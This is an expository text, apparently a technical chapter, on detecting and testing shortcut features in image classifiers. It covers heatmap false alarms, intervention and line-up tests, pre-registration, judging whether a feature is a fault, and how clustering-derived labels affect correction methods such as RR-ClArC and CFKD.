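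*The data-hypothesis relationship* objects that finding an irrelevant gorilla is nothing like making a scientific discovery. This objection is weaker for an audit, where an irrelevant object is often what the analyst needs to find. A more serious problem is that the students with hypotheses had extra work to do. In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher defend the design as a homage to the original gorilla experiment, in which viewers counting basketball passes overlook a person in a gorilla suit. But neither experiment separates the effect of holding a hypothesis from the effect of being busy.

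People who say they noticed nothing may also have perceived more than they report. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes five experiments with more than 25,000 people, in which groups of observers could correctly report features of objects they all said they had not noticed. A direct question, such as what is in the lower left corner, may therefore get a more informative answer than "Nothing unusual here."

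### Finding a tag in a sound model

Telling analysts about a shortcut can also mislead them, because a heatmap can highlight a feature that the model ignores. Adebayo and colleagues measured this risk with models whose behaviour they had checked. To check a model, they took images that lacked the planted feature and that the model had assigned to other classes, added the feature, and counted how many the model then assigned to the class associated with it. They called a model sound if fewer than 10 per cent of the images changed to that class, and a shortcut model if more than 85 per cent did.

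Adebayo and colleagues' false-alarm measure compares a sound model's heatmaps with a shortcut model's heatmaps for the same images, all of which contain the shortcut feature. If the two sets look alike, an analyst could easily mistake the sound model for a flawed one. A variant compares the sound model's heatmaps with an ideal map in which only the shortcut feature is bright. Both measures use structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and scores above 0.75 as high.

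For dog pictures with a tag, the heatmaps resembled the ideal tag map to the following degree:

| Heatmap method | Shortcut model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With plain gradients, the sound model's heatmaps looked more like the ideal tag map than the shortcut model's did. The methods separated the models better on hand X-rays, where integrated gradients scored 0.67 for the shortcut model and 0.46 for the sound one. Structural similarity compares whole images, so dark areas shared by the maps may have raised all these scores.

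An analyst who expects a tag and sees a bright one can therefore find apparent support in a sound model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bright tag appears in the heatmaps of 90 per cent of models that use the tag and 60 per cent of models that ignore it. If the analyst starts out thinking that there is a 50 per cent chance that the model uses the tag, the bright patch should raise this to

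(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

or 60 per cent. An analyst who starts at 10 per cent should move only to 14 per cent. It is no bias to start with a high figure if there is a good reason for it, such as a known problem with the dataset. The bias lies in treating the bright patch as proof, as if sound models never produced one.

The user study provides no evidence that heatmaps misled people in this way, because informed participants who saw them still gave the sound model a 4. But when the shortcut was a blurred background, even an analyst who suspected it would have found little to confirm it in the shortcut models' heatmaps, which had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.35 to the ideal map.

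### Whether clusters change the picture

No published experiment seems to have tested how expectations affect people who read explanation clusters. Adebayo and colleagues did not show their participants clusters, and LRP was not among the heatmap methods they tested, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to SpRAy.

Clustering might make an unknown shortcut easier to find. Adebayo and colleagues explain that heatmaps help with this only if the analyst looks at images that contain the shortcut feature and generates them for the class associated with it. On images without the feature, most methods still produced different heatmaps for sound and shortcut models, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42, but an analyst usually has only one model and can't make that comparison. SpRAy can group the tagged images before anyone suspects a tag, much as it exposed the padding around the aeroplane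 pictures.

Automatic concept discovery, a related method, was less successful. It cuts images into segments, a step SpRAy does not depend on, and then clusters the segments, so nobody has to propose a concept in advance. Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation algorithms, but these isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and were ineffective for stripes and blur.

Interpreting even a perfect cluster takes the specialist knowledge that Delzer and Bender assume. In the X-ray experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, the models estimated the age of a child's bones and the shortcut was a hospital tag. A radiologist knows that the finger joints are a valid sign of bone age and the tag is not, so could accept a bright patch on the joints and investigate one on the tag. The same knowledge could also lead the radiologist to accept a bright joint without checking whether the model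 uses the joint's shape or some flaw in the image at the same spot.

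## Testing a stated cause before believing it

An intervention test can distinguish two possible causes that fall in the same part of a heatmap, such as the shape of a finger joint and a flaw in the image. The analyst changes the suspected feature, leaves the rest of the image unchanged, and measures how the output changes. This is the best evidence available for a stated cause, but an edit can alter more than the analyst intended. An analyst who expects a certain result can also keep adjusting the test until it appears.

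### Writing a prediction that could fail

"The model relies on source tags" is too vague to test, because almost any result would fit it. A usable prediction specifies the pictures, the edit and the outcome. For example, if we remove the tag from tagged horse pictures that the model gets right, the model will stop answering "horse" for at least half of them. The analyst should also write down what result would make them reject the proposed cause.

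The next step is to list rival causes and what each one predicts. Most pictures in the invented horse cluster had a tag, a portrait format and the same photographer. If the tag matters, removing it should change the model's answer, and turning a portrait picture into a landscape one should not. If the format matters, the reverse should hold. If the photographer's lighting matters, neither edit should change the answer much. In every such test, the model may also react to the editing itself. Blacking out the lower left corner is therefore a poor test, because the result should be the same whether the model relies on a tag, relies on a date stamp or reacts to black patches in general.

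The analyst then chooses the edit, the number of images and the threshold before running the test, much as Johnson and colleagues set a 20-point performance gap before judging descriptions of slices. It makes sense to set the threshold relative to a control edit. For instance, the analyst could require that the share of answers that change when the tag is removed be at least 30 percentage points higher than the share that change when a neutral patch is pasted in. No general rule gives the right number, but a claim that the model relies mainly on the tag needs a higher threshold than a claim that it uses the tag at all.

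The test needs images that played no part in forming the hypothesis. The cluster's own images will tend to support the stated cause because the analyst chose that cause to fit them. The simplest precaution is to split the dataset before clustering, explore one half and keep the other unseen for the test. If half the data contains only a few examples of the feature, the analyst can collect new images or add the feature to images of something else.

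### The source-tag and padding tests

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the source tag both by removing it and by adding it. When they edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The bright patch disappeared from its heatmap, and the rest of the map stayed the same. The neural network's output and heatmap hardly changed, which suggests that the edit had not spoiled the picture in general. They then added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the Fisher vector classifier had correctly classified as not a horse. With the tag, it classified the picture as a horse. The meadow cannot explain the change, since it was there before, but it may have helped, and adding the tag might not have been enough for a picture of a car in a street.

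The paper shows these edits on individual pictures and does not count how many tagged pictures change their label. It also compares tagged and untagged horses across the test set. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses, while the network was largely unaffected. This comparison covers many pictures but changes none of them, so the tagged ones might also be easier to classify for another reason, such as lighting or pose. Those differences could not explain the results of the edits, so the edits and the comparison support each other well.

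The padding test is more thorough. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had filled out each photograph by copying the pixels at its edge. In the small cluster that revealed what manual inspection had missed, the heatmaps had bright bands along the top and bottom borders. The stated cause was that the network took a smooth, uniform border as a sign of an aeroplane. To test it, the researchers made the pictures square in five other ways:

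- mirroring the image at its edges;
- cropping it to a square;
- padding it with sky blue;
- padding it with one random colour;
- padding it with random noise.

On aeroplane pictures, all five methods lowered the average aeroplane score. Noise, which puts the most structure at the border, lowered it most. A uniform random colour lowered it less, and sky blue much less still. Cropping also lowered it more than sky blue did. Each method has side effects. For example, cropping enlarges whatever is in the centre, and mirroring can repeat a cloud. Noise alone would have been weak evidence, because it might lower the score for any object. The order of the effects is more convincing, because it follows from the stated cause but not from general damage to the pictures.

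The researchers then repeated the test on all the test pictures without an aeroplane label, which they had not used to form the hypothesis. Mirroring, cropping and noise again lowered the aeroplane score, but padding with a suitable uniform colour raised it. An edit that merely damaged the pictures would be unlikely to raise the score for aeroplanes. They also split these pictures into about 3,800 landscape ones, which needed padding at the top and bottom, and about 900 portrait ones, which needed it at the sides. Uniform padding raised the score less at the sides, which is consistent with the bright bands in the heatmaps, although the two groups also contain different pictures.

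These results are average changes in a score, and they suggest that the padding was one of several cues the network used to recognise aeroplanes. Overall, the network gave relatively little weight to the surroundings of aeroplanes. This conclusion is more modest than the one about the source tag.

### A worked example with forty pictures

Suppose an analyst collects 40 new horse pictures, all tagged, in portrait format and correctly classified by the model. The analyst makes three edited versions of each and counts how often the model stops classifying them as "horse". The figures are invented.

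| Edit | Predictions that flip | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tag and fill the gap with the surrounding grass | 28 of 40 | 70% |
| Change the format to landscape and keep the tag | 2 of 40 | 5% |
| Paste a neutral patch the size of the tag onto an empty area | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |

Removing the tag passes both thresholds, since it flips 70 per cent of the predictions, 62.5 points more than the neutral patch. With 40 pictures, the 95 per cent interval for the 70 per cent is roughly 55 to 82 per cent. The prediction flipped only when the tag was removed for at least 25 pictures, and only with the patch for at most three. If the two edits were equally disruptive, a split that uneven would occur fewer than five times in a million, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

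The test shows that, for most pictures of this kind, the model needs the tag to answer "horse". Neither the format nor the editing explains this, and the photographer's lighting alone can't either, because it stayed the same when the tag was removed. But the model might respond to the tag only under that lighting. To check this, the analyst would have to remove tags from other photographers' pictures too.

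The test does not show whether a tag is enough to produce the answer "horse", or which property of the tag matters, such as its lettering, sharp edges or position. To find out whether a tag is enough, the analyst would have to add tags to pictures of cars and cows. In the 12 pictures where the answer stayed the same, the model's score may still have fallen. If the model answers "horse" whenever its score is above 0, a fall from 5 to 1 does not change the answer. Recording the scores as well as the answers would show whether the tag had no effect in those pictures or whether other evidence was enough to keep the score above 0.

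Portrait format hardly affects the model's answer, but it may still explain why these pictures formed their own cluster, as it probably did in the original analysis. Measuring an intervention's effect on the model's output doesn't test that explanation, because it tests only what caused the prediction.

### When the edit itself changes the answer

The neutral patch is there because image classifiers can react strongly to missing pieces. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. The network misclassified a picture of a flatworm whether they removed the most relevant squares, the least relevant ones or a random selection. One of its wrong answers was "crossword puzzle", which a picture full of black squares resembles. Over many images, its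 answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as mazes and cartons.

Jain and colleagues also showed how this affects a removal test. They used LIME, a method that scores regions of an image, and removed the highest-scoring regions first to see how soon the model's answer changed. For the ResNet-50, removing random regions changed the answer about as quickly as removing the ones LIME had picked. Without that random comparison, an analyst could have taken the test as confirming almost any cause.

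Vision transformers avoid most of the problem because they divide an image into tiles and can process it with some tiles left out, whereas convolutional networks need a complete image. Retraining convolutional networks on images with half the squares missing made them less sensitive to gaps, but the analyst would then be testing a different model from the one under audit.

Filling a gap with a plain colour may also leave the information in place, because a grey rectangle in the tag's exact position still shows that the picture had one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that a fixed replacement value does not necessarily remove information. Filling the area with nearby grass is better, and trying two or three different fillings shows whether the choice matters.

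Some features can't be cut out of an image, and editing them can change other features too. Blurring a picture removes fine texture, which may be a valid sign of the object, and sharpening it adds detail that the camera never recorded. Making a face older changes its skin, hair and shape together. If an analyst recolours purple tissue to look pink, the cell nuclei may lose contrast, and a model that properly relies on nuclei would then change its answer too. For colour, it helps to try many small shifts, including some no larger than the variation within a single hospital, and to have a pathologist check that the tissue still shows the same disease.

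### Generated counterfactual images

Features like these are one reason to let software make the edit. A counterfactual image, like those in the Two4Two experiment, should change the model's answer while staying as close to the original as possible. Modern methods use image generators trained on many pictures, so the result can look natural, unlike a pasted patch.

*Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) shows that the same data and causal diagram are compatible with different counterfactual images, so there is no single correct one. A generator could picture the same woman twenty years older in several ways, and which one it produces depends on what it learned from its training pictures. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes an earlier method that, when used to make young faces look old, put dark patches on some women's chins. The older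 men in the training data often had beards. If a classifier changes its answer for such a picture, the analyst cannot tell whether it responded to age or to the patch.

An edit can also change attributes that nobody would notice. In an experiment with chest X-rays, *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) found that a standard generation method, when used to change only whether a medical finding was present, also shifted the patients' apparent race and sex. The paper's own method reduced these unwanted shifts. Few readers could spot a change of apparent race in an X-ray, so the analyst needs separate software to measure such attributes before and after the edit.

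An image can also flip a prediction without any meaningful change, because classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial patterns, slight alterations that mean nothing to a person but strongly affect the output. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a classifier for blond hair. On a measure of flips that carry over to other models, one competing method scored 96.5 per cent and the paper's own method 58.9 per cent, but the competitor often worked by painting masks and textures over the faces. A high flip rate is therefore not enough, and the analyst should look at a random sample of the pairs as well as the best ones.

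Bender and colleagues built a check into their method. The method represents each image as a combination of thousands of components, changes one or two of them, and generates a new image. A simplified copy of the classifier first predicts which changes should flip the classification. The method then runs the real classifier on the new image to see whether the classification changes, and analyses the image again to confirm that the intended component moved in the intended direction.

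One test of this method used a classifier that distinguished fireboats from lifeboats, with training pictures selected so that a jet of water would be a shortcut. The water-jet component had 444 predicted flips, of which 109 worked on the real classifier and 92 also passed the final check. A component automatically labelled "hertfordshire" had the second-highest number of predicted flips, 309, but only four survived testing. An analyst relying on the predicted flips alone would have spent time explaining a component that hardly mattered.

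The generated pairs also corrected misleading names. In a classifier of freight and passenger cars, one component had the label "tracks", but the pictures showed that it represented a central view down receding rails. The edited pictures often had no railway car left in them, and the classifier still labelled the empty track a freight car. Edits that remove the car are a poor test of how rails affect the classification of a picture that contains one. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that many of these edits recompose the whole scene. Their check confirms that one number changed as intended, but not that everything else stayed the same or that a person would recognise the change. The first author judged which of the railway and boat components were shortcuts, and Bender and colleagues call for a blinded study with other people.

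### Hiding the real plot among dummies

An intervention test examines the cause of a prediction, and a line-up can separately test whether the cluster is more than a chance pattern. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) proposed the line-up, which works like a police identity parade, in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*. The analyst creates 19 dummy datasets in which the pattern could appear only by chance, plots them in the same way as the real data, and puts the real plot at a random position among them. A reader who has never seen the real plot then picks the plot that looks most different.

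If the real data are no different from the dummies, the reader picks the real plot with probability 1/20, or 0.05. With five readers who choose independently, the probability that at least three pick it is

P(X ≥ 3) = Σₖ₌₃⁵ C(5, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.001

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k readers out of five. For at least two readers, the probability is about 0.02.

That probability holds only if the readers choose independently. Even without a real pattern, one of the 20 plots will look the oddest by chance, and all five readers may notice it. If they always agree, they provide no more evidence than one reader, and the probability goes back up to 0.05. *vinference*, a software package for analysing line-ups, therefore distinguishes between designs in which everyone sees the same dummies and those with fresh data and dummies each time. Fresh dummies alone may not help much.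 If readers agree perfectly about which plots look odd, five of them looking at the same real plot among different dummies still give a probability of about 0.04.

Real readers fall somewhere in between. In *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 11 of 73 people picked the real plot. The simple calculation gives a probability of about 0.001, but the paper reports 0.0171, probably because it allows for this dependence. *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, by VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues, provides a method that accounts for how much attention different dummies attract.

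Most of the evidence that line-ups work comes from simpler plots. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) applied them to plots of the errors left over by regression models. Standard statistical tests indicated a problem almost twice as often as people did, often because of departures too small to see. The paper also describes a case closer to explanation clusters, in which researchers in a published study saw groups of genes separate in a two-dimensional plot although the groups did not differ. Line-ups are designed to catch that mistake. They do not remove every quirk of perception, since readers in the regression experiment noticed a triangular pattern slightly more easily when it pointed one way than the other.

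The analyst who found the cluster cannot be the reader because, as Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010) explain in *Graphical Inference for Infovis*, someone who has seen the real data may recognise it. They also suggest practising on dummy plots alone, because people underestimate how much structure chance produces. In their example, nine histograms seem to show that accuracy differs between tasks, although all nine come from the same flat distribution. Groups may still exist even if nobody picks the real plot, especially with t-SNE, which can hide small ones.

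### What counts as a fair dummy for attribution maps

A line-up can only rule out the explanation used to generate its dummies, so the analyst has to decide in advance what the dummies should share with the real maps. The published experiments used geographical maps and plots of ordinary numerical data, and there seems to be no accepted method for making dummy attribution maps.

The easiest way to make a dummy plot is to take each cell of the 20 by 20 grid and shuffle its scores at random among the images. Each cell keeps its range of scores, but scores in neighbouring cells no longer rise and fall together as they do in a real heatmap, where a horse's head covers several cells. Readers would probably pick out the real plot at once, which would show only that heatmaps contain shapes.

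A better dummy preserves the relations between cells but has no separate groups. The analyst can draw artificial maps from one bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real maps. With 400 cells, this means estimating 80,200 variances and covariances, far too many for a class of 300 images. A 5 by 5 grid requires only 325 estimates, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found the same main patterns at that size. But real scores tend to have many values near zero and a few very large ones, so readers might still pick out the real plot by its outliers.

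The most informative dummies come from other models, but they also take the most computation. The analyst trains 19 copies of the classifier on pictures without tags and computes their heatmaps for the original tagged pictures. These dummies share with the real plot the photographs, the attribution method and any tendency of that method to highlight a tag that the model ignores. If the real plot still stands out, its groups probably come from what the model learned about tags. This line-up requires a suspected cause, so it doesn't help an analyst who has only a puzzling cluster.

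Any dummies the analyst chooses must go through the same clustering and plotting steps as the real maps. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) warns that giving the real data its own colour defeats a line-up, because the difference then comes from the plot's design and not the data. ViRelAy colours points by cluster, so each dummy needs its own cluster labels and the same set of colours as the real plot. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014) points out that 19 dummies are a small sample of all those possible. A single striking dummy can draw readers away from a real pattern, so a borderline line-up is worth repeating with a new set.

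### Blind readers, counter-examples and pre-registration

A second reader who hasn't been told the stated cause looks at the cluster's pictures and writes down what recurs. This reader or another can also judge whether each edited picture still looks natural before learning how the model answered. Blinding catches errors that come from the first analyst's expectations, though the evidence for this is indirect. In the scatterplot experiment by Xiong and colleagues, people's beliefs shifted their estimates of the same data, and a reader without the belief should not make that error. No trial seems to have measured how much blinding improves the reading of explanation clusters. Blinding offers little protection against mistakes caused by the pictures themselves, such as the one most people made with the concept rows in the Two4Two experiment.

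A search for counter-examples shows when a stated cause is too broad or too narrow. Besides exceptions inside and outside the cluster, the analyst looks for tagged pictures of other objects that the model does not call horses. The evidence for this check is better. Wason's students kept wrong rules because they tested only sets of numbers that fitted those rules, and about half of the slice descriptions in the study by Johnson and colleagues failed when the researchers checked them on other pictures. If two features always occur together in the data, however, a search cannot separate them and the analyst needs an intervention.

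The analyst should count the exceptions in a table instead of relying on an impression formed picture by picture. *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions* reports an experiment in which people rated the effectiveness of a supposed cause that made no difference. Those who saw the cases one at a time gave it an average rating of 59 out of 100, compared with 40 for those who saw the totals in a tree diagram. The correct rating was zero, so showing totals reduces the illusion but does not remove it. For the source tag, the table needs four counts: tagged pictures the model calls a horse, tagged pictures it does not, and the same two counts for untagged pictures.

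Pre-registration means depositing the prediction, the rivals, the images, the edits and the threshold in a dated record before running the test. It reveals whether the analyst changed the threshold after seeing the result, and it exposes tests that the analyst ran but left out. This matters for line-ups as much as for edits, because an analyst who runs 20 independent line-ups on clusters that are not real, with one reader each, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success.

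The case for pre-registering audits rests mainly on this arithmetic and on practice in other fields. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends labelling exploratory analyses so that readers treat their findings as hypotheses, but this advice concerns reporting and does not show that registered audits reach better conclusions. An analyst can still explore freely and then register only the test of what they find. Registration also does not fix a badly designed test. If the plan has no neutral patch, an analyst who follows it still cannot tell whether the model uses the tag or reacts to any edit.

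## Deciding whether a cause is a fault, and what a wrong label costs

An intervention test can show that a model uses a feature, but not whether it should. That is a normative question whose answer depends on what people want the model for, so two analysts who accept the same test result can still disagree about it. A wrong answer either leaves a fault in place or leads someone to remove information that the model was right to use.

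### Four standards for calling a feature a fault

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious. Formal definitions are only part of it. Researchers also judge a correlation by what it does in practice, using four standards:

- relevance: the feature should have something to do with the task;
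- generalisability: it should still work on new data;
- human-likeness: a person doing the same task would use it;
- harmfulness: using it should not cause social or ethical harm.

The source tag fails the first three. Hurdles are harder to judge because a person who saw a blurred animal among hurdles would also guess it was a horse. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for testing reliance on misleading backgrounds, accepts that people use context too. It counts a feature as harmful if the feature alone can trigger a prediction when the object is absent. The tag is a fault by this standard because adding it to a picture of a car made the model answer "horse". An analyst would need pictures of hurdles without horses to decide whether the hurdles are also a fault.

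A model's reliance on follicle size is a fault because of how toxicologists use the counts. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) explains that they compare the numbers of primordial and growing follicles in the female offspring of rats that did and did not receive a chemical. If a chemical made follicles smaller without affecting their maturity, a model that relies on size would count some growing follicles as primordial, and the toxicologists would see a change in maturity that had not happened. The same model might still do well on untreated animals.

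Tissue colour can predict cancer well within the hospitals that supplied the images. Delzer and Bender imagine one hospital that mainly screens healthy people and another that specialises in breast cancer. A model that learned to tell their equipment apart would usually be right, but would tend to miss cancers at the screening hospital. In one of their experiments, such a model classified 99 per cent of the validation images correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of images from each combination of hospital and diagnosis, it classified only 9.2 per cent correctly in the combination where it did worst.

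*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* describes two cases where the possible harm is clearer. In a collection of skin photographs, colourful plasters appeared only beside benign moles, so a model that relied on them could mistake a cancer for a harmless mole. Another model used shirt collars as a sign that a face was male. The link may well hold in new photographs too, but the researchers object that the model would repeat a stereotype and misclassify women who wear collars.

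### Whose expectation decides

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* acknowledges that whether a cause is a fault often depends on domain knowledge and on what people expect of the model. For example, it says that bare torsos should not indicate the swimming trunks class "in any way", although a person might reasonably use a torso as context. The paper concludes that a person still has to make the final decision, because harmless clusters can be more distinct than faulty ones.

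They also say that existing explanation methods suffer from a human "investigator bias", because the results depend on which concepts the examiner thinks to test and how well they read the heatmaps. They give this bias as a reason for using SpRAy but do not measure it. SpRAy can reveal a feature nobody had in mind, but it does not help the analyst decide whether that feature is a fault, and the analyst's expectations affect that decision as much as before.

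It makes sense for the analyst to identify the cause and for somebody else to decide whether it is a fault. An analyst who has spent days finding a feature may be reluctant to call it harmless. A toxicologist can make the decision about follicle size. For tissue colour, a pathologist knows which differences come from staining, but the decision also requires knowing which hospitals will use the model. The collar case needs little technical knowledge, and the people whom the model misclassifies should have a say.

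The record should contain the stated cause, the size of its effect in the intervention test, the intended use, the standard applied, the name of whoever made the decision, any dissent, and the conditions for reopening the question. For example, a hospital might accept a model that relies slightly on tissue colour, on condition that somebody repeats the test when the hospital buys a new scanner. If the feature varies by degree, the record should also include a cut-off. Delzer and Bender had to label every follicle small or large, although many were close to the boundary.

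### Nine datasets with a known shortcut

Many methods for correcting a model require labels showing which training images contain the shortcut. An analyst can produce these by giving every image in a cluster the same label, but any mistake in drawing the cluster then becomes a mistake in the labels. Delzer and Bender measured how much such mistakes matter in a study from April 2026.

They made two versions of each of four datasets and used the follicle images unchanged, which gave nine variants. In the simplest dataset, Squares, the model has to classify a small square as dark or bright, and the brightness of the background is the shortcut. The other three datasets are smiling faces with a watermark, blond hair with gender as the shortcut, and Camelyon17, the tissue images from two hospitals.

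Each of the eight constructed variants has 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. The two classes and the two values of the shortcut define four groups. In the symmetric version, the groups have 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, so the shortcut gives the right answer for 98 per cent of them. In the asymmetric version, they have 250, 250, 490 and 10. The smallest groups each have eight training images and two validation images. The follicle data are less extreme, with 93 training images in the smallest group.

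The main measure was average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups:

AGA = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4

In the symmetric version, a model that uses only the shortcut gets 100, 0, 0 and 100 per cent accuracy on the four groups. Its average group accuracy is therefore 50 per cent, although its ordinary accuracy is 98 per cent. The uncorrected model for symmetric Squares came close, averaging 51.1 per cent across groups on the test set.

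To get labels from clusters, the researchers tried many settings and outlined the groups by hand in ViRelAy. Of these settings, the choice of network layer had the greatest effect. For Squares, a middle layer separated the groups better than a deep one, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last layers.

Four variants gave no usable labels: both versions of the blond-hair data, symmetric Camelyon17, and asymmetric Smiling. The paper's text appears to be mistaken in naming symmetric Smiling as the version left out. The results table includes it, and the label-quality table has figures for it but blanks for the asymmetric version.

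The successes are also less encouraging than they look, because the researchers knew the shortcut and could keep tuning, extensively for some datasets, until the groups matched it. The researchers doubt that somebody who did not know what the shortcut was, or that there was one, could reproduce the result.

Overall label accuracy can hide serious errors in small groups. In symmetric Smiling, about 96 per cent of the cluster-derived labels were right, but only 13 of the 42 images they placed in the two rare groups belonged there.

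### What the wrong labels did to the corrections

Delzer and Bender tested four correction methods that need such labels. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the network's last layer on a balanced sample. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly. Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, belong to a family called class artifact compensation and look for a direction in the network's internal activity that represents the shortcut. One way to find the direction is to take images of one class and subtract averages:

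v = (average activity with the feature) − (average activity without it)

P-ClArC removes the component of the activity that lies along v. RR-ClArC instead retrains the model with a penalty:

loss = classification error + λ(∇f · v)²

Here ∇f · v is the rate at which the model's output changes as the activity moves along v, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Training therefore discourages the model from responding to whatever v represents.

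Wrong labels can make v represent something other than the watermark. Only six of the 30 non-smiling faces in the bold-watermark cluster belonged there, and about four of the other 470 also had a bold watermark, so the watermark enters v at 19 per cent of its proper strength (6/30 − 4/470). If the 24 wrongly included faces all had a dark background that the other 470 lacked, the background would enter at 80 per cent.

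*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* reports a real case of this kind. In the ImageNet class "stole", a type of shawl, every picture with rounded corners also showed the same person in the same blue stole, and the direction captured both. P-ClArC removed the corners as intended when applied at an early layer. At a later layer, it mainly reduced the relevance of the stole, a valid feature, and the relevance of the corners increased.

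The table gives RR-ClArC's average group accuracy on the test sets. The share of wrong labels is calculated from the group sizes and label accuracies that Delzer and Bender published.

| Dataset | Wrong cluster labels | No correction | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, cluster labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 0.3% | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 0.7% | 68.1% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
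| Smiling, symmetric | 4% | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 17% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Follicles | 12% | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

The share of wrong follicle labels is uncertain because the published group sizes are inconsistent. One table gives 660 images for a group that has 459 according to the dataset description.

With cluster labels, RR-ClArC lost about two-thirds of its gain on Smiling and left the follicle model worse than before. These falls of 11 or 12 points may not be due to wrong labels, because changes of similar size evidently occur even when the cluster labels hardly differ from the correct ones. On symmetric Squares, where only three labels in 1,000 were wrong, the result rose by 7 points. On asymmetric Squares, with seven wrong labels, P-ClArC fell by 9 points, from 85.2 to 76.2 per cent.

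Across the four methods and five variants, models corrected with cluster labels scored lower than those corrected with true labels in 14 of 20 comparisons, higher in five and the same in one. Even with imperfect labels, the corrected model did better than the uncorrected one in 19 of the 20. These counts exclude the four variants where the clusters gave no usable labels.

### Choosing a model with two validation images

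Much of the instability comes from how the researchers chose the final model. RR-ClArC has many settings, so they trained many versions and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. In a group of two images, one mistake lowers the group's accuracy by 50 points and the average by 12.5, while one mistake in a group of 98 lowers the average by about a quarter of a point.

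The symmetric variants have four such rare validation images. A version that gets half of all rare images right has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right, so about six in 100 such versions should have a perfect score. A much better version, which gets 80 per cent of rare images right, gets all four right only 41 per cent of the time. The search can therefore easily select a lucky version over a good one. The test sets were much larger, with 1,600 images for Squares and 19,400 for Smiling, so the scores describe the chosen versions well, even though chance affected which version the researchers chose.

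This probably explains the odd result for symmetric Squares. With true labels, three versions tied for the best validation score, and Delzer and Bender averaged their test results. With cluster labels, a single version had the best validation score, and it also happened to score best on the test set.

On Smiling, wrong labels did harm mainly by affecting which version was chosen on validation score. A good correction was still possible despite the errors in v, because the version ranked twelfth on validation would have done about as well on the test set as the best version trained with true labels. But some of the validation images labelled as rare were ordinary ones, which a model can get right by using the watermark. A version could therefore score higher on validation by relying on the watermark, which was the fault the researchers wanted to remove.

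An expert could avoid some of this by checking the images assigned to the rare groups before anyone uses them. For Smiling, the expert would check 42 images and remove the 29 wrong ones, but would not recover the seven rare images that the clusters had missed.

With cluster labels, the follicle validation scores also had no meaningful relation to the test scores. The two-image problem does not explain this, because the validation set was a tenth of 1,507 images and had larger groups. Delzer and Bender suggest SpRAy may have found a different shortcut, but they could not check this, and the clusters seemed roughly sorted by size. The follicle test set was also only about 150 images, so its scores are less precise than the others.

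### Asking an expert about altered images

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), in which an expert, called the teacher, judges altered images one at a time. The method needs neither clusters nor labels for the shortcut.

Software changes an image until the model changes its answer. If the model relies on the watermark, the software may change the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder. The expert compares the two pictures and sees that the person is still not smiling. The altered picture is then added to the training data with the label "not smiling", which gives a rare group a new example. If the software has instead changed the mouth so that the person smiles, the expert accepts the new class. The 2023 version also adds these pictures, with their new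 label, whereas Delzer and Bender discarded them because they mostly enlarge groups that are already large. The model is then retrained on the extended data.

Because the software makes new examples, CFKD can work even when a rare group is empty. It also needs no group labels to choose the final model. Bender and colleagues use feedback accuracy instead:

feedback accuracy = (altered images the teacher accepts) / (all altered images)

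If the teacher accepts 300 of 1,000 altered images before the correction and 800 afterwards, feedback accuracy rises from 0.3 to 0.8. A change in the model's answer then more often matches a real change of class.

In the comparison by Delzer and Bender, CFKD had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine variants and the second best on two more, although the other methods had true labels. On symmetric Smiling it reached 79.6 per cent, compared with 68.7 for RR-ClArC, and it was the only method that greatly improved a blond-hair model. A high average did not mean that CFKD worked well for every group, since accuracy on its worst group in symmetric Smiling was only 51.2 per cent. The comparison is not fully independent, because Bender helped to develop CFKD.

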